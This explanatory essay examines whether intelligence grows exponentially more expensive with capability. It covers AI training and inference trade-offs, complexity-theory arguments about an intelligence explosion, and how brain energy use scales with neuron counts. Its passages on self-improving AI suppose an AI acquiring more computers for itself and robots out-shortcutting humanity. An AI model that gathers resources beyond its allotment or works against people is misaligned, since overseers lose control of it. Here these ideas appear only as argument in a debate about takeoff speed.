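# How the Cost of Intelligence Grows with Capability: Running and Designing Smarter Systems

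## What does it mean to say that intelligence gets exponentially more expensive?

The cost of intelligence is the energy, computation, money, and research effort needed to obtain and run a system with a given level of cognitive ability. In debates about artificial intelligence, people often claim that this cost rises exponentially, meaning that each equal step up in ability multiplies the cost by the same factor. If each step doubles the cost, a system ten steps smarter costs about a thousand times as much.

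The claim bears on whether AI progress will slow down, continue or accelerate, because AI companies increasingly use AI systems to help build the next ones. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether anything like this happens depends on how much work the next improvement takes compared with how much extra work the last one makes possible.

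In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the return on improving an AI is well below one for one, the process fizzles. If it is slightly above, AI adds to growth much as other technologies have, at a gradually rising pace. If it is far above, there is an explosion. The fizzle scenario, which Yudkowsky describes without endorsing, assumes that each further gain takes exponentially more work, so an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of *w*. With the natural logarithm, a million units of work return about 13.8. Reinvesting those 13.8 units on top of the million raises the return by roughly 0.00001.

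History gives no single rule for how the cost of intelligence grows. Yudkowsky notes that a chess program needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in rating, while Intel's exponentially growing research budgets produced exponential growth in chip speed, which doubled in less time than the budgets did. So we have to examine the evidence case by case, first defining "cost" and "more intelligent" in each.

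### Running cost and design cost

Running cost is what a finished system consumes each time it works. An adult human brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. An airliner's running cost is mostly the fuel it burns on each flight, and an AI model's is the computation behind each answer, called inference compute.

Design cost is what it takes, once, to develop a system of that ability. For a species, that means selection over many generations. For an airliner, it means years of engineering and test flights before it carries passengers. For an AI model, it means research plus the training run, in which computers adjust the model's weights, or internal numbers, using a very large set of examples.

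The cost of designing a smarter system and the cost of running it need not grow together. A better wing might take ten years to design and then let a plane burn less fuel than the old one did. In AI the gap is already wide. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* points out that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), while each running instance needs a few dozen.

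Developers can also trade training costs against running costs. They can train a small model for longer than usual, which makes it cheaper to run at the same quality, or they can train less and let the model make many attempts at each problem. Epoch AI models output as proportional to *R* · *T*^*c*, where *R* is running compute, *T* is training compute, and *c* measures the rate of exchange between them. It estimates that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is exactly 1, a developer who uses ten times the training compute can get the same output with a tenth of the running compute. This trade works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, but that is enough to make running costs misleading on their own. If smarter models cost no more to run, developers may have spent more on training them.

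### Why training counts as design

Training belongs under design, even though people think of a child's learning as part of living, because weights are data. Once a training run ends, anyone who holds the weights can copy them. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) makes this point about virtual structures in general, whose only costs are the initial development, the memory to store them and the computation to run them.

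A developer can spread the design cost over every copy. If the design costs *D*, each copy costs *R* to run and there are *N* copies, the cost per copy is *D*/*N* + *R*. Spread over a million copies, a design cost of 100 million dollars adds 100 dollars to each. A million copies is plausible, since Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies of it. The paper adds that if each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many. A high running cost therefore also leaves fewer copies to share the design cost.

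Animals have nothing like this. A newborn inherits a genome, which carries the results of all past selection, but it has to grow a brain and learn from scratch. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the brain accounts for roughly 87% of the body's resting energy use in a newborn and 44% in a five-year-old, compared with 20–25% in an adult. Growth in size doesn't fully explain this, because the brain's energy use peaks at around four to five years of age, when its growth is nearly complete. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* links the peak to the density of synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at the adult rate of 20 watts, a brain would use about 3,150 kilowatt-hours over eighteen years of growing up, and each new child needs that energy again.

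Each person is raised only once, but the species must spend the resources again for every new person. This matters when people compare the energy used to raise a child with the energy used in a training run, because the training run produces a design that any number of machines can use, while the upbringing produces one adult.

Teaching narrows the gap, since no pupil has to rediscover arithmetic, but each pupil still has to learn it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers recounts how a teacher in a Berkeley audience applied Good's argument to teaching. If we trained a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, that person could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion should follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better, and suspects that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. One could add that even a perfect superteacher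 would have to teach every new class from the beginning.

### Linear, power-law and exponential cost

Write *I* for the level of intelligence and *C* for the cost, of either kind. Three formulas cover most of what people have in mind:

- linear: *C* = *aI*
- power law: *C* = *aI*^*k*
- exponential: *C* = *a* · *b*^*I*, with *b* greater than 1

Here *a*, *k* and *b* are constants. The power law is linear when *k* = 1, quadratic when *k* = 2 and cubic when *k* = 3. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the costs are as follows.

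| *I* | Linear (*I*) | Quadratic (*I*²) | Cubic (*I*³) | Exponential (2^*I*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 216 | 64 |

In the table, cubic cost is higher than exponential cost from level 2 to level 9, and falls behind only at level 10, where cubic cost is 1,000 and exponential cost is 1,024. "Exponential" describes the shape of a curve, not its height. With *b* = 1.01, going up 100 levels would less than triple the cost, while quadratic cost would grow by a factor of 10,000 between level 1 and level 100. But for any *b* greater than 1, exponential cost eventually overtakes every power law.

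Sub-exponential cost is any cost that grows more slowly than every exponential, so linear, quadratic and cubic costs are all sub-exponential. The ratio of the cost at each level to the cost at the level before distinguishes exponential growth from a power law. Under exponential growth the ratio is constant, as in the last column, where the cost doubles at every step. Under a power law it shrinks towards 1. In the linear column, for example, the cost doubles between levels 1 and 2 but rises by only a fifth between levels 5 and 6.

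Total cost differs from marginal cost, which is the extra cost of one more step. Under linear cost, every step costs the same. Under quadratic cost, the steps cost 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, so each improvement costs more than the last even though the growth isn't exponential. "Every new generation costs more than the one before" is therefore true of quadratic cost and many other curves. Under the doubling curve, marginal cost also grows exponentially, and moving from level 5 to level 6 costs 32, as much as level 5 costs in total.

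Design cost may also include building every intermediate system. If each one has to be built from scratch, reaching level 6 on the doubling curve costs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 units. That is about twice the cost of the last system alone, and the total still grows exponentially. On the quadratic curve, the total is 91 units instead of 36, and over many levels it grows as the cube of the level. Including the intermediate systems can therefore change the exponent of a power law, but it doesn't turn a power law into an exponential.

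### How the answer depends on the scale

So far we have assumed that *I* is a number with a settled meaning. Suppose cost is exponential in *I*, so that *C* = *a* · *b*^*I*. We can define a new measure of intelligence, *J* = *b*^*I*, which ranks every system in the same order. Cost is linear in *J*, because *C* = *aJ*.

Changing the scale can also turn a linear cost into an exponential one. If cost is linear in intelligence, *C* = *aI*, and we measure intelligence by its logarithm, *L* = log_*b* *I*, then *I* = *b*^*L* and *C* = *a* · *b*^*L*, which is exponential in *L*. A power law also becomes exponential, since *aI*^*k* equals *a* · (*b*^*k*)^*L*. In both cases, the machines and their costs stay the same, and only the scale for intelligence changes.

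Chess shows that this is a practical problem. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the Elo ratings given to players and programs are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On that measure, the ratio between two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If each 400-point gain takes ten times the computing power, the computing power needed grows exponentially with Elo and linearly with the odds. If each gain takes a hundred times as much, the growth is exponential in Elo and quadratic in the odds. Ord observes that the chess progress writers describe as merely linear could equally be described as exponential.

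The same ambiguity affects arguments about how much better hardware has increased machine intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that the number of transistors on the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and argues that if intelligence had kept pace, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent. They evidently aren't, but this comparison only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, which Elo, for example, lacks.

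If an intelligence scale has a maximum, cost can grow even faster than exponentially. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, and then converts it to a new scale, 1/(1 − *I*). Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfect play becomes infinity. If each of those steps costs ten times as much as the last, cost is linear on the new scale, but on the original scale it grows without limit as the program nears 1, faster than any exponential. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, because a score of 0.501 is only slightly better than 0.5, though he admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

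These are the scales that come up most often:

- Test loss is a language model's average penalty for mispredicting text that was not in its training data; lower is better, and text is unpredictable enough that the loss never reaches zero.
- An Elo rating ranks players, or AI models, by their results against each other, and equal gaps stand for equal odds of winning.
- An IQ score gives a person's place among other people, by convention with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70.
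- A benchmark index boils down results on many tests to one number, which means that somebody has to decide how much each test counts.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

The best-known time horizons come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They are appealing because they are measured in hours, a unit that seems to mean something outside the test. But Ord compares them to mean time between failures, an engineering measure that becomes infinite when a system simply stops making mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR sets, but it could still be poor at learning or original work.

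The question also becomes partly circular under one definition of intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord cites, defines intelligence as the ability to learn many skills efficiently, so it is measured as capability *per unit of input*, where the inputs include data and compute. By that definition, a system that reaches the same skill with half the compute is more intelligent, so the definition of intelligence already depends on cost.

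I. J. Good's problem suggests that the question still has content, because the units of intelligence cancel out. If going from level *I* to the next takes 2^*I* years of research by a single human, and AI systems at level *I* do 2^*I* such years of research per calendar year, then every step takes one calendar year. Progress is steady even though the research required for each step grows exponentially. If the systems instead do only *I* human years of research per calendar year, the steps from levels 3, 4 and 5 take about 2.7, 4 and 6.4 years. Using another scale for intelligence would change both formulas but not the time between any two particular systems. That time depends on both how much research is required and how fast the systems can do it, so knowing that one of these grows exponentially isn't enough to tell whether progress will speed up or slow down.

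### What a claim has to specify

To be testable, a claim that intelligence gets exponentially more expensive has to name the cost and its unit. The brain takes 8% of the body's energy in mice, 13% in monkeys and 20–25% in humans, according to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*. That share roughly triples from mouse to human, but the difference in watts is far greater because a person weighs more than two thousand times as much as a mouse. It also helps to say whether the cost is for a smarter system or for more of the same, as when a thousand copies of a model cost a thousand times as much to run as one. Faster chips let a model finish sooner, but Hutter questions whether an algorithm that gives exactly the same answers faster is more intelligent.

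Anyone making the claim then has to specify its scale and the range over which it holds. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) does both for running cost. Herculano-Houzel estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans, so the brain's total consumption is linear in its number of neurons. This result doesn't show how ability grows with the number of neurons, so it isn't yet an answer about intelligence. The range matters because different curves can look alike over a short stretch. In the table above, quadratic cost and the doubling curve agree exactly at levels 2 and 4 and differ by one unit at level 3. Three slightly noisy measurements at these levels couldn't distinguish the curves, but their forecasts for level 20 are 400 and about a million.

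Finally, the claim's meaning depends on whether technology is held fixed. Yudkowsky gives figures for two chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop chip at 2.4 billion. That is about 500 points more on a fifth of the computing power, even though any one program requires exponentially more computing to gain extra rating points. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly argues that, in modern AI, the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly over time. The cost of buying the best system on the market this year may therefore rise exponentially with capability, but that same capability may get cheaper each year.

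## Is designing a smarter mind exponentially hard in principle?

Some writers have tried to answer this question using computational complexity theory, without measuring any brain or AI model. The theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If designing minds is a problem whose difficulty grows steeply, each smarter system will take far more work to design than the last, no matter who designs it.

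Problems differ enormously in how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. Sorting a list of *n* names takes around *n* · log(*n*) comparisons, so a computer can sort almost any list. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through *n* cities, and every known method that guarantees the best answer can take time that grows exponentially with *n*. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

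Suppose computers become a trillion times faster. They can then solve problems a million times bigger in the same time if the number of steps grows as the square of the problem's size, but only about 40 units bigger if the number of steps doubles with each added unit of size.

### The proportionality thesis

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires that a smarter machine can design an even smarter one, and that the gains stay large. Chalmers calls this second, missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% smarter than its designers can build one 10% smarter than itself, and so on, intelligence grows exponentially from one generation to the next.

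Chalmers lists several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or smarter systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If gains kept halving like this, they would total only about 21%, however many generations followed. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosophers who defend an intelligence explosion have never adequately supported growth assumptions like this thesis. The complexity argument goes further by giving a reason to think those assumptions are false.

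### Naam's analogy with chemistry

In February 2014 the science fiction writer Ramez Naam made the argument in two guest essays on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, both of which Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. Naam was arguing against the "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes godlike almost at once by upgrading itself or designing a line of successors. In Dvorsky and Naam's debate *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, he says he fully believes that machines smarter than people are possible in principle, but that being twice as smart as a human doesn't mean you can make yourself infinitely smart.

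Naam's main example is computational chemistry, which simulates molecules on computers. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet the simulations are still hard because even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to *N*², the square of the problem's size. Naam supposed that designing intelligence is also an *N*² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it would then be able to design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

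In the second essay, Naam allows that the difficulty of designing a smarter mind might grow as the square, as the cube or exponentially. A reader, Paul Baumbart, modeled these possibilities in a spreadsheet and plotted how an AI's intelligence would change over time. Naam reports that growth ran away under linear difficulty and leveled off in every other model, and concludes that almost any non-linear difficulty rules out a runaway.

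In chemistry, *N* is the size of the simulated system. Naam replaces it with the intelligence of the system to be designed, but he gives no separate evidence that the same exponent, or any particular exponent, applies to intelligence.

### Bowyer's conjecture and Felten's chess graph

The engineer Adrian Bowyer (2017) asked what the computational complexity of general intelligence is. At one extreme, the complexity is linear, and a computer ten times bigger or faster is ten times smarter. At the other, it is exponential, and becoming ten times smarter takes a computer about 22,000 times bigger or faster, a figure he gets from *e*^10. His personal guess is that general intelligence will turn out to be exponentially hard. Machines would then struggle to obtain the resources for smarter versions of themselves, and he would consider the danger from them negligible.

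The 22,000 is only an illustration, because if the resources required grow exponentially with intelligence, the increase needed to get "ten times smarter" depends on the starting level. If level *I* requires *e*^*I* units of resources, going from level 1 to level 10 multiplies the requirement by about 8,100, and going from level 2 to level 20 multiplies it by about 66 million.

Bowyer's evidence is thin, as he largely admits. He observes that the data used to teach neural networks had grown exponentially while the machines had become only slightly smarter, and that human intelligence took three billion years to evolve. Both points concern the difficulty of designing intelligence. He is much more optimistic about running it, and thinks the time a trained network needs to answer grows only as the logarithm of its size. But that covers only waiting time. A bigger network still does more arithmetic,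 even if it does much of it in parallel.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, had better data. In January 2018, on the blog of the university's center for technology policy, he showed a graph of the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. The line is remarkably straight for more than 30 years, although computing capacity grew exponentially and the performance of algorithms did much the same. If designing machines were like chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its performance as a designer. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, reaching roughly *T* · log(*T*) after time *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten doesn't claim to know that design works this way, but he finds it very plausible and thinks the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion.

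Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports that some readers objected by pointing to a new program, AlphaZero, which Felten's graph didn't include, while others said that linear gains in Elo should count as exponential gains in quality. The Elo objection is serious, because equal gains in rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. Felten's *T* · log(*T*) follows if a machine's yearly output of design work scales like its rating. If the output scales like the odds, and the odds rise in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential. We can't determine from the chess graph which of these assumptions is correct.

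Similar evidence from other fields is open to the same doubt. Thorstad cites findings that exponential improvements in hardware have brought linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs, but in each case someone had to choose the scale for measuring those gains. The LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* makes an extreme choice of scale by defining intelligence as the logarithm of effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. By that definition, linear gains in intelligence require exponential growth in effective compute, whatever the evidence. The definition leaves open how much each extra unit of intelligence achieves, which the post predicts will vary from task to task.

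### Naam's number, reworked

Naam's figure of 70% doesn't follow from his assumptions, which are in the caption under Baumbart's graph. Under those assumptions, intelligence is the ability to do AI research, an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, and quadratic difficulty means that level 2 is four times as hard as level 1. The calculation below is a reconstruction from those assumptions, not Naam's or Baumbart's own.

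Suppose that designing a system at intelligence level *I* takes *I*² units of work. The original team, at level 1, builds a system at level 2, so it does 4 units of work in one design period. Since intelligence here means research ability, a system at level *I* does 4*I* units in the same time. The level-2 system therefore does 8 units, enough to build a successor at level √8 ≈ 2.83, which is 141% of its own intelligence. Naam's figure of 70% is about 1/√2, so he seems to have divided by √2 instead of multiplying. Gwern argues more simply that the figure is doubtful because an AI could always copy itself, and so "design" a successor 100% as intelligent, with almost no effort.

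What happens after that depends on whether each generation starts from scratch or builds on earlier work, a detail missing from the caption. The table gives the level reached after each of the first six design periods. The exponential case uses 2^*I*, so level 2 also takes 4 units of work. In the linear case, level 2 takes 2 units, so a system at level *I* does 2*I* units of work per period.

| Cost of level *I* | Earlier work | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
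|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I* | discarded | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| *I* | kept | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 | 162 | 486 |
| *I*² | discarded | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| *I*² | kept | 2 | 3.46 | 5.08 | 6.80 | 8.57 | 10.38 |
| 2^*I* | discarded | 2 | 3 | 3.58 | 3.84 | 3.94 | 3.98 |
| 2^*I* | kept | 2 | 3.58 | 4.72 | 5.50 | 6.07 | 6.52 |

If difficulty is linear, intelligence grows exponentially whether or not each design starts from scratch, as the proportionality thesis requires. If difficulty is quadratic and each design starts from scratch, every level is twice the square root of the one before, and the sequence converges on 4. A system at level 4 does 16 units of work per period, exactly enough to design another system at level 4. This is also a form of Chalmers's case of diminishing returns, since a 10% gain in the designer's intelligence produces a gain of about 5%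 in the system it designs and about 2.4% in that system's successor.

If designers keep their earlier work, quadratic difficulty puts no ceiling on intelligence. The total work done after the next period is *I*² + 4*I*, or (*I* + 2)² − 4, so each period adds slightly less than 2 levels and growth is nearly linear. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) also finds linear growth, using a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Bostrom's explosion assumes that this resistance stays constant or falls, but Benthall lets it rise linearly with intelligence, as the marginal cost of *I*² does.

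If difficulty grows exponentially and work carries over from one period to the next, the system's level grows roughly logarithmically. After a hundred periods it reaches about level 12, compared with about level 195 if difficulty grows quadratically.

The rows in which work is discarded show the convergence Naam described, so the spreadsheet may have used that rule. In practice, AI developers discard only some of their earlier work. They often train a new model's weights from scratch, but they keep the algorithms, the code and what they learned from failed experiments.

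Naam's wider claim holds up better after the correction than his number does. With fixed time and resources, quadratic difficulty produces no runaway under either rule. But linear growth still eventually passes any level, and the ceiling of 4 isn't low either. If level 1 stands for the whole team that built the first AI, as in Naam's first essay, level 4 has four times that team's research ability. Giving every generation four times as long, or four times the computers, also raises the ceiling from 4 to 16 under quadratic difficulty, though only to about 6.8 under exponential difficulty.

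### How far do hard problems hold an AI back?

Gwern reconstructs a broader argument that critics of AI risk draw from complexity theory. They argue that most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve are in difficult complexity classes, and that no agent can solve large instances of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, so it earns only slightly greater rewards and has little long-term effect. Since this applies to every AI, AI as a whole would change little. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds the premises questionable or false.

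Complexity results often describe the worst case and an exact answer, but practical problems seldom require either. Researchers have solved traveling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly. Even Naam's chemists use approximations, because the exact physics is intractable. Naam listed some important cases of protein folding as exponentially difficult, but Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The program only has to solve the kind of folding problems that occur in living things, not every possible one. Approximation has limits, since for some problems even a rough answer is hard to guarantee in the worst case.

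Two agents can also face the same growth rate and perform very differently, because complexity classes leave out constant factors such as hardware speed. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that a limit on what computers can solve would plausibly apply to human brains too, so robots would only need better imperfect shortcuts than ours to defeat humanity. Careful programming and specialized chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster. If running time grows with the square of the problem's size, a thousandfold speedup lets a program solve problems about 32 times as large in the same time. If running time doubles with each step up in size, each thousandfold speedup adds only about ten steps.

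The spreadsheet in Naam's second essay leaves out hardware improvements that the AI doesn't make itself. Gwern objects that the argument assumes fixed resources, when a capable AI could acquire more computers, as technology companies have done. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, agrees with Naam that a hard takeoff is unlikely, partly because testing improvements takes time. If an AI that occupies 10,000 computers wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each takes 12 hours of training and testing, testing them one after another takes 1.4 years. But Hertling also expects hardware to keep getting cheaper. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI would need about 100 computers after ten years and only one after twenty.

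Gwern's other replies are about what a little extra intelligence is worth. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. The Elo formula gives it an expected score of 94% in a single game and, ignoring draws, about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Advantages in business and research can build up in a similar way, and a successful AI, unlike a chess champion, can be copied. Gwern also argues from neuron counts that human intelligence took a lot of resources, yet humans still transformed the planet. These are good reasons to expect small gains to matter, but they don't rule out that each step takes twice the resources of the last.

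### Hard tasks and hard designs

The biggest gap in the complexity argument is the difference between solving a hard problem and designing something that solves it. Complexity theory describes how the time needed to plan a route grows with the number of cities, but not how long it takes to write a good route planner. Programmers don't have to rewrite the planner each time a company adds a city.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, conflates the difficulty of a problem with the difficulty of designing something that can solve it when he argues that some mathematical problems are so complicated that people who work on them need never worry about running out of work. Gwern replies that chess and Go are computationally difficult in the same way, yet programs already play both far better than any human. An easy task can also need a solver that is very hard to design.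 A person recognizes a face in a fraction of a second, but researchers took decades to build machines that could do it well.

Designing a smarter mind could be hard because the design work itself consists of hard problems. A comment on the LessWrong post *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* argues that circuit design and memory management involve versions of the traveling salesman problem and other NP-hard problems, so an AI that improves its own hardware and software could soon meet diminishing returns. This is a better argument than the analogy with chemistry because it identifies actual steps in building a computer. But human engineers face the same problems, and they have improved chips enormously using approximate solutions. NP-hardness may make the perfect layout infeasible to find, but it is weak evidence about how hard the next improvement will be.

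Benthall asks more directly how much a system could improve at one central task, prediction, by modifying itself. He considers four things it might improve. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect or faster than the hardware allows. Without data, it can't intelligently improve its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. More data would help, but the system has to collect it from the outside world, and the effort this takes depends on its surroundings. Benthall concludes that rewriting its own software won't take a system far. That follows only if the system is already close to these limits, and he doesn't estimate how close present or future systems are.

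How fast the difficulty of increasing intelligence grows also depends on the method, and a designer can switch methods. One of Bowyer's readers suggested that if people or computers found a better method than evolution's, they would quickly overtake it. Bowyer agreed, and said that the complexity of neural networks, which both brains and current AI use, would then be irrelevant. His conjecture therefore applies only to neural networks, and he didn't think theory alone would settle it even for them. He proposed counting the neurons and connections in the brains of squirrels, crows, ants and other animals, and plotting them against a ranking of the species' intelligence, to see whether being ten times as smart takes ten times as much brain or 22,000 times as much.

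## How much more does a bigger brain cost to run, and what does it buy?

Bowyer's graph requires, for each species, a measure of intelligence and a count of neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. Neuroscientists now have good neuron counts. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stains the ones that came from neurons and counts a sample under a microscope. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) draws on counts for more than 30 species of mammals. Nobody has an equally good measure of intelligence, so we know much more about how much energy a bigger brain uses than about how much intelligence it adds.

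### What a neuron costs

Herculano-Houzel calculated how much energy a neuron uses by dividing published measurements of glucose use in the brains of awake, resting animals by her neuron counts. The table shows five of her six species. The daily energy figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying each species' neuron count by the six-species average of about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons.

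| Species | Neurons | Measured glucose use per neuron (billionths of a micromole per minute) | Estimated cost of the brain (kcal per day) | The same in watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Rat | 200 million | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 4.9 | 38 | 1.8 |
| Baboon | 11 billion | 6.0 | 66 | 3.2 |
| Human | 86 billion | 5.4 | 516 | 25 |

From mouse to human, the number of neurons increases by a factor of 1,213 and measured glucose use by a factor of 1,264. From macaque to human, the factors are about 13 and 15. A power law fitted to all six species has an exponent of 0.99, so glucose use grows almost linearly with the number of neurons. The estimate for humans is higher than the usual figure of 400 kilocalories, as is the measured glucose use, at about 485, but these differences are small compared with the thousandfold range across species.

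Larger brains use less energy for their size than smaller ones. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the brain's energy use grows as its volume to the power of 0.86. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* uses a similar exponent to calculate that a brain with 100 times the volume uses about 50 times the energy. A body 100 times larger needs only about 31 times the energy, so the brain still becomes more energy-intensive relative to the rest of the animal. Energy use per gram of brain falls because larger brains have fewer neurons in each gram, while energy use per neuron stays the same. By Herculano-Houzel's counts, a milligram of human brain holds about a third as many neurons as a milligram of mouse brain, and it also uses about a third as much glucose.

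Six species is a small sample, and oxygen use, a second measure of the brain's energy consumption, was available for only four of them. Among those four, energy use per neuron varied by a factor of 1.8, though with no trend by brain size. Energy use also differs greatly within each brain. A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles most perception and planning, uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The six-species average holds across species because most mammals have around four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. A species that added only cortical neurons would need about 15.5 kilocalories a day for each extra billion.

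Outside the mammals, energy use per neuron can be quite different. *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* is both the title and the result of a study of pigeons by von Eugen and colleagues (2022). So a brain's energy use may well be linear in its number of neurons within a group of animals that share a basic design, but the energy used per neuron varies between groups.

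Even if a brain's energy use grows only in proportion to its number of neurons, an animal may not be able to eat enough to support a bigger brain. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain has about 30 billion neurons and needs 180 kilocalories a day. In months when fruit is scarce, female orangutans eat at most 1,800 kilocalories a day and lose weight. Compared with an ancestor whose brain was the size of an orangutan's, a modern human has almost 60 billion more neurons and needs about 360 more kilocalories a day to run them, which would be a fifth of those 1,800 kilocalories.

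Larger neurons have more membrane to keep electrically charged, so they should use more energy, but in these data they don't. Herculano-Houzel infers that they must save energy elsewhere, for example by having fewer synapses or firing less. If she is right, neurons that use the same amount of energy may not do the same amount of signalling, so a brain with ten times as many neurons may do less than ten times as much.

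### Packing and wiring

Besides using more energy, a bigger brain takes up more space, and signals take longer to cross it. According to *In the Light of Evolution*, a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times larger. The average neuron gets bigger as rodent brains gain neurons, but stays about the same size in primates.

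The capybara, a very large rodent, has a brain about as heavy as a rhesus macaque's, between 70 and 80 grams. The capybara's brain has about 1.5 billion neurons and should use 9 kilocalories a day, while the macaque's has around 6.4 billion and should use 38. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would have only about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have 100 billion neurons.

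If energy use follows the number of neurons, a 45-kilogram rodent brain would need only about 600 kilocalories a day, not much more than a human brain, although the article says it would need far too much energy. The animal's main problems would then be carrying the brain and sending signals across it. Primates' small neurons reduce the brain's weight and the distance signals travel, but not the energy each neuron uses. A gram of primate brain uses more energy than a gram from a rodent brain of the same size because it contains more neurons.

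Distance matters because distant regions of the brain have to be wired together. Grey matter contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their local connections. White matter consists mainly of axons, the long fibres that carry signals between distant regions. As brains get larger, white matter grows faster than grey matter. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) attributed this to the longer fibres that larger brains need. Later studies agree on the direction but not on the exact rate. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) found that white matter in the cortex grows as grey matter to the power of 1.28 across 45 species of mammals. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) used scans of 201 brains and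 found an exponent of 1.16. At these rates, ten times as much grey matter comes with 14 to 19 times as much white matter.

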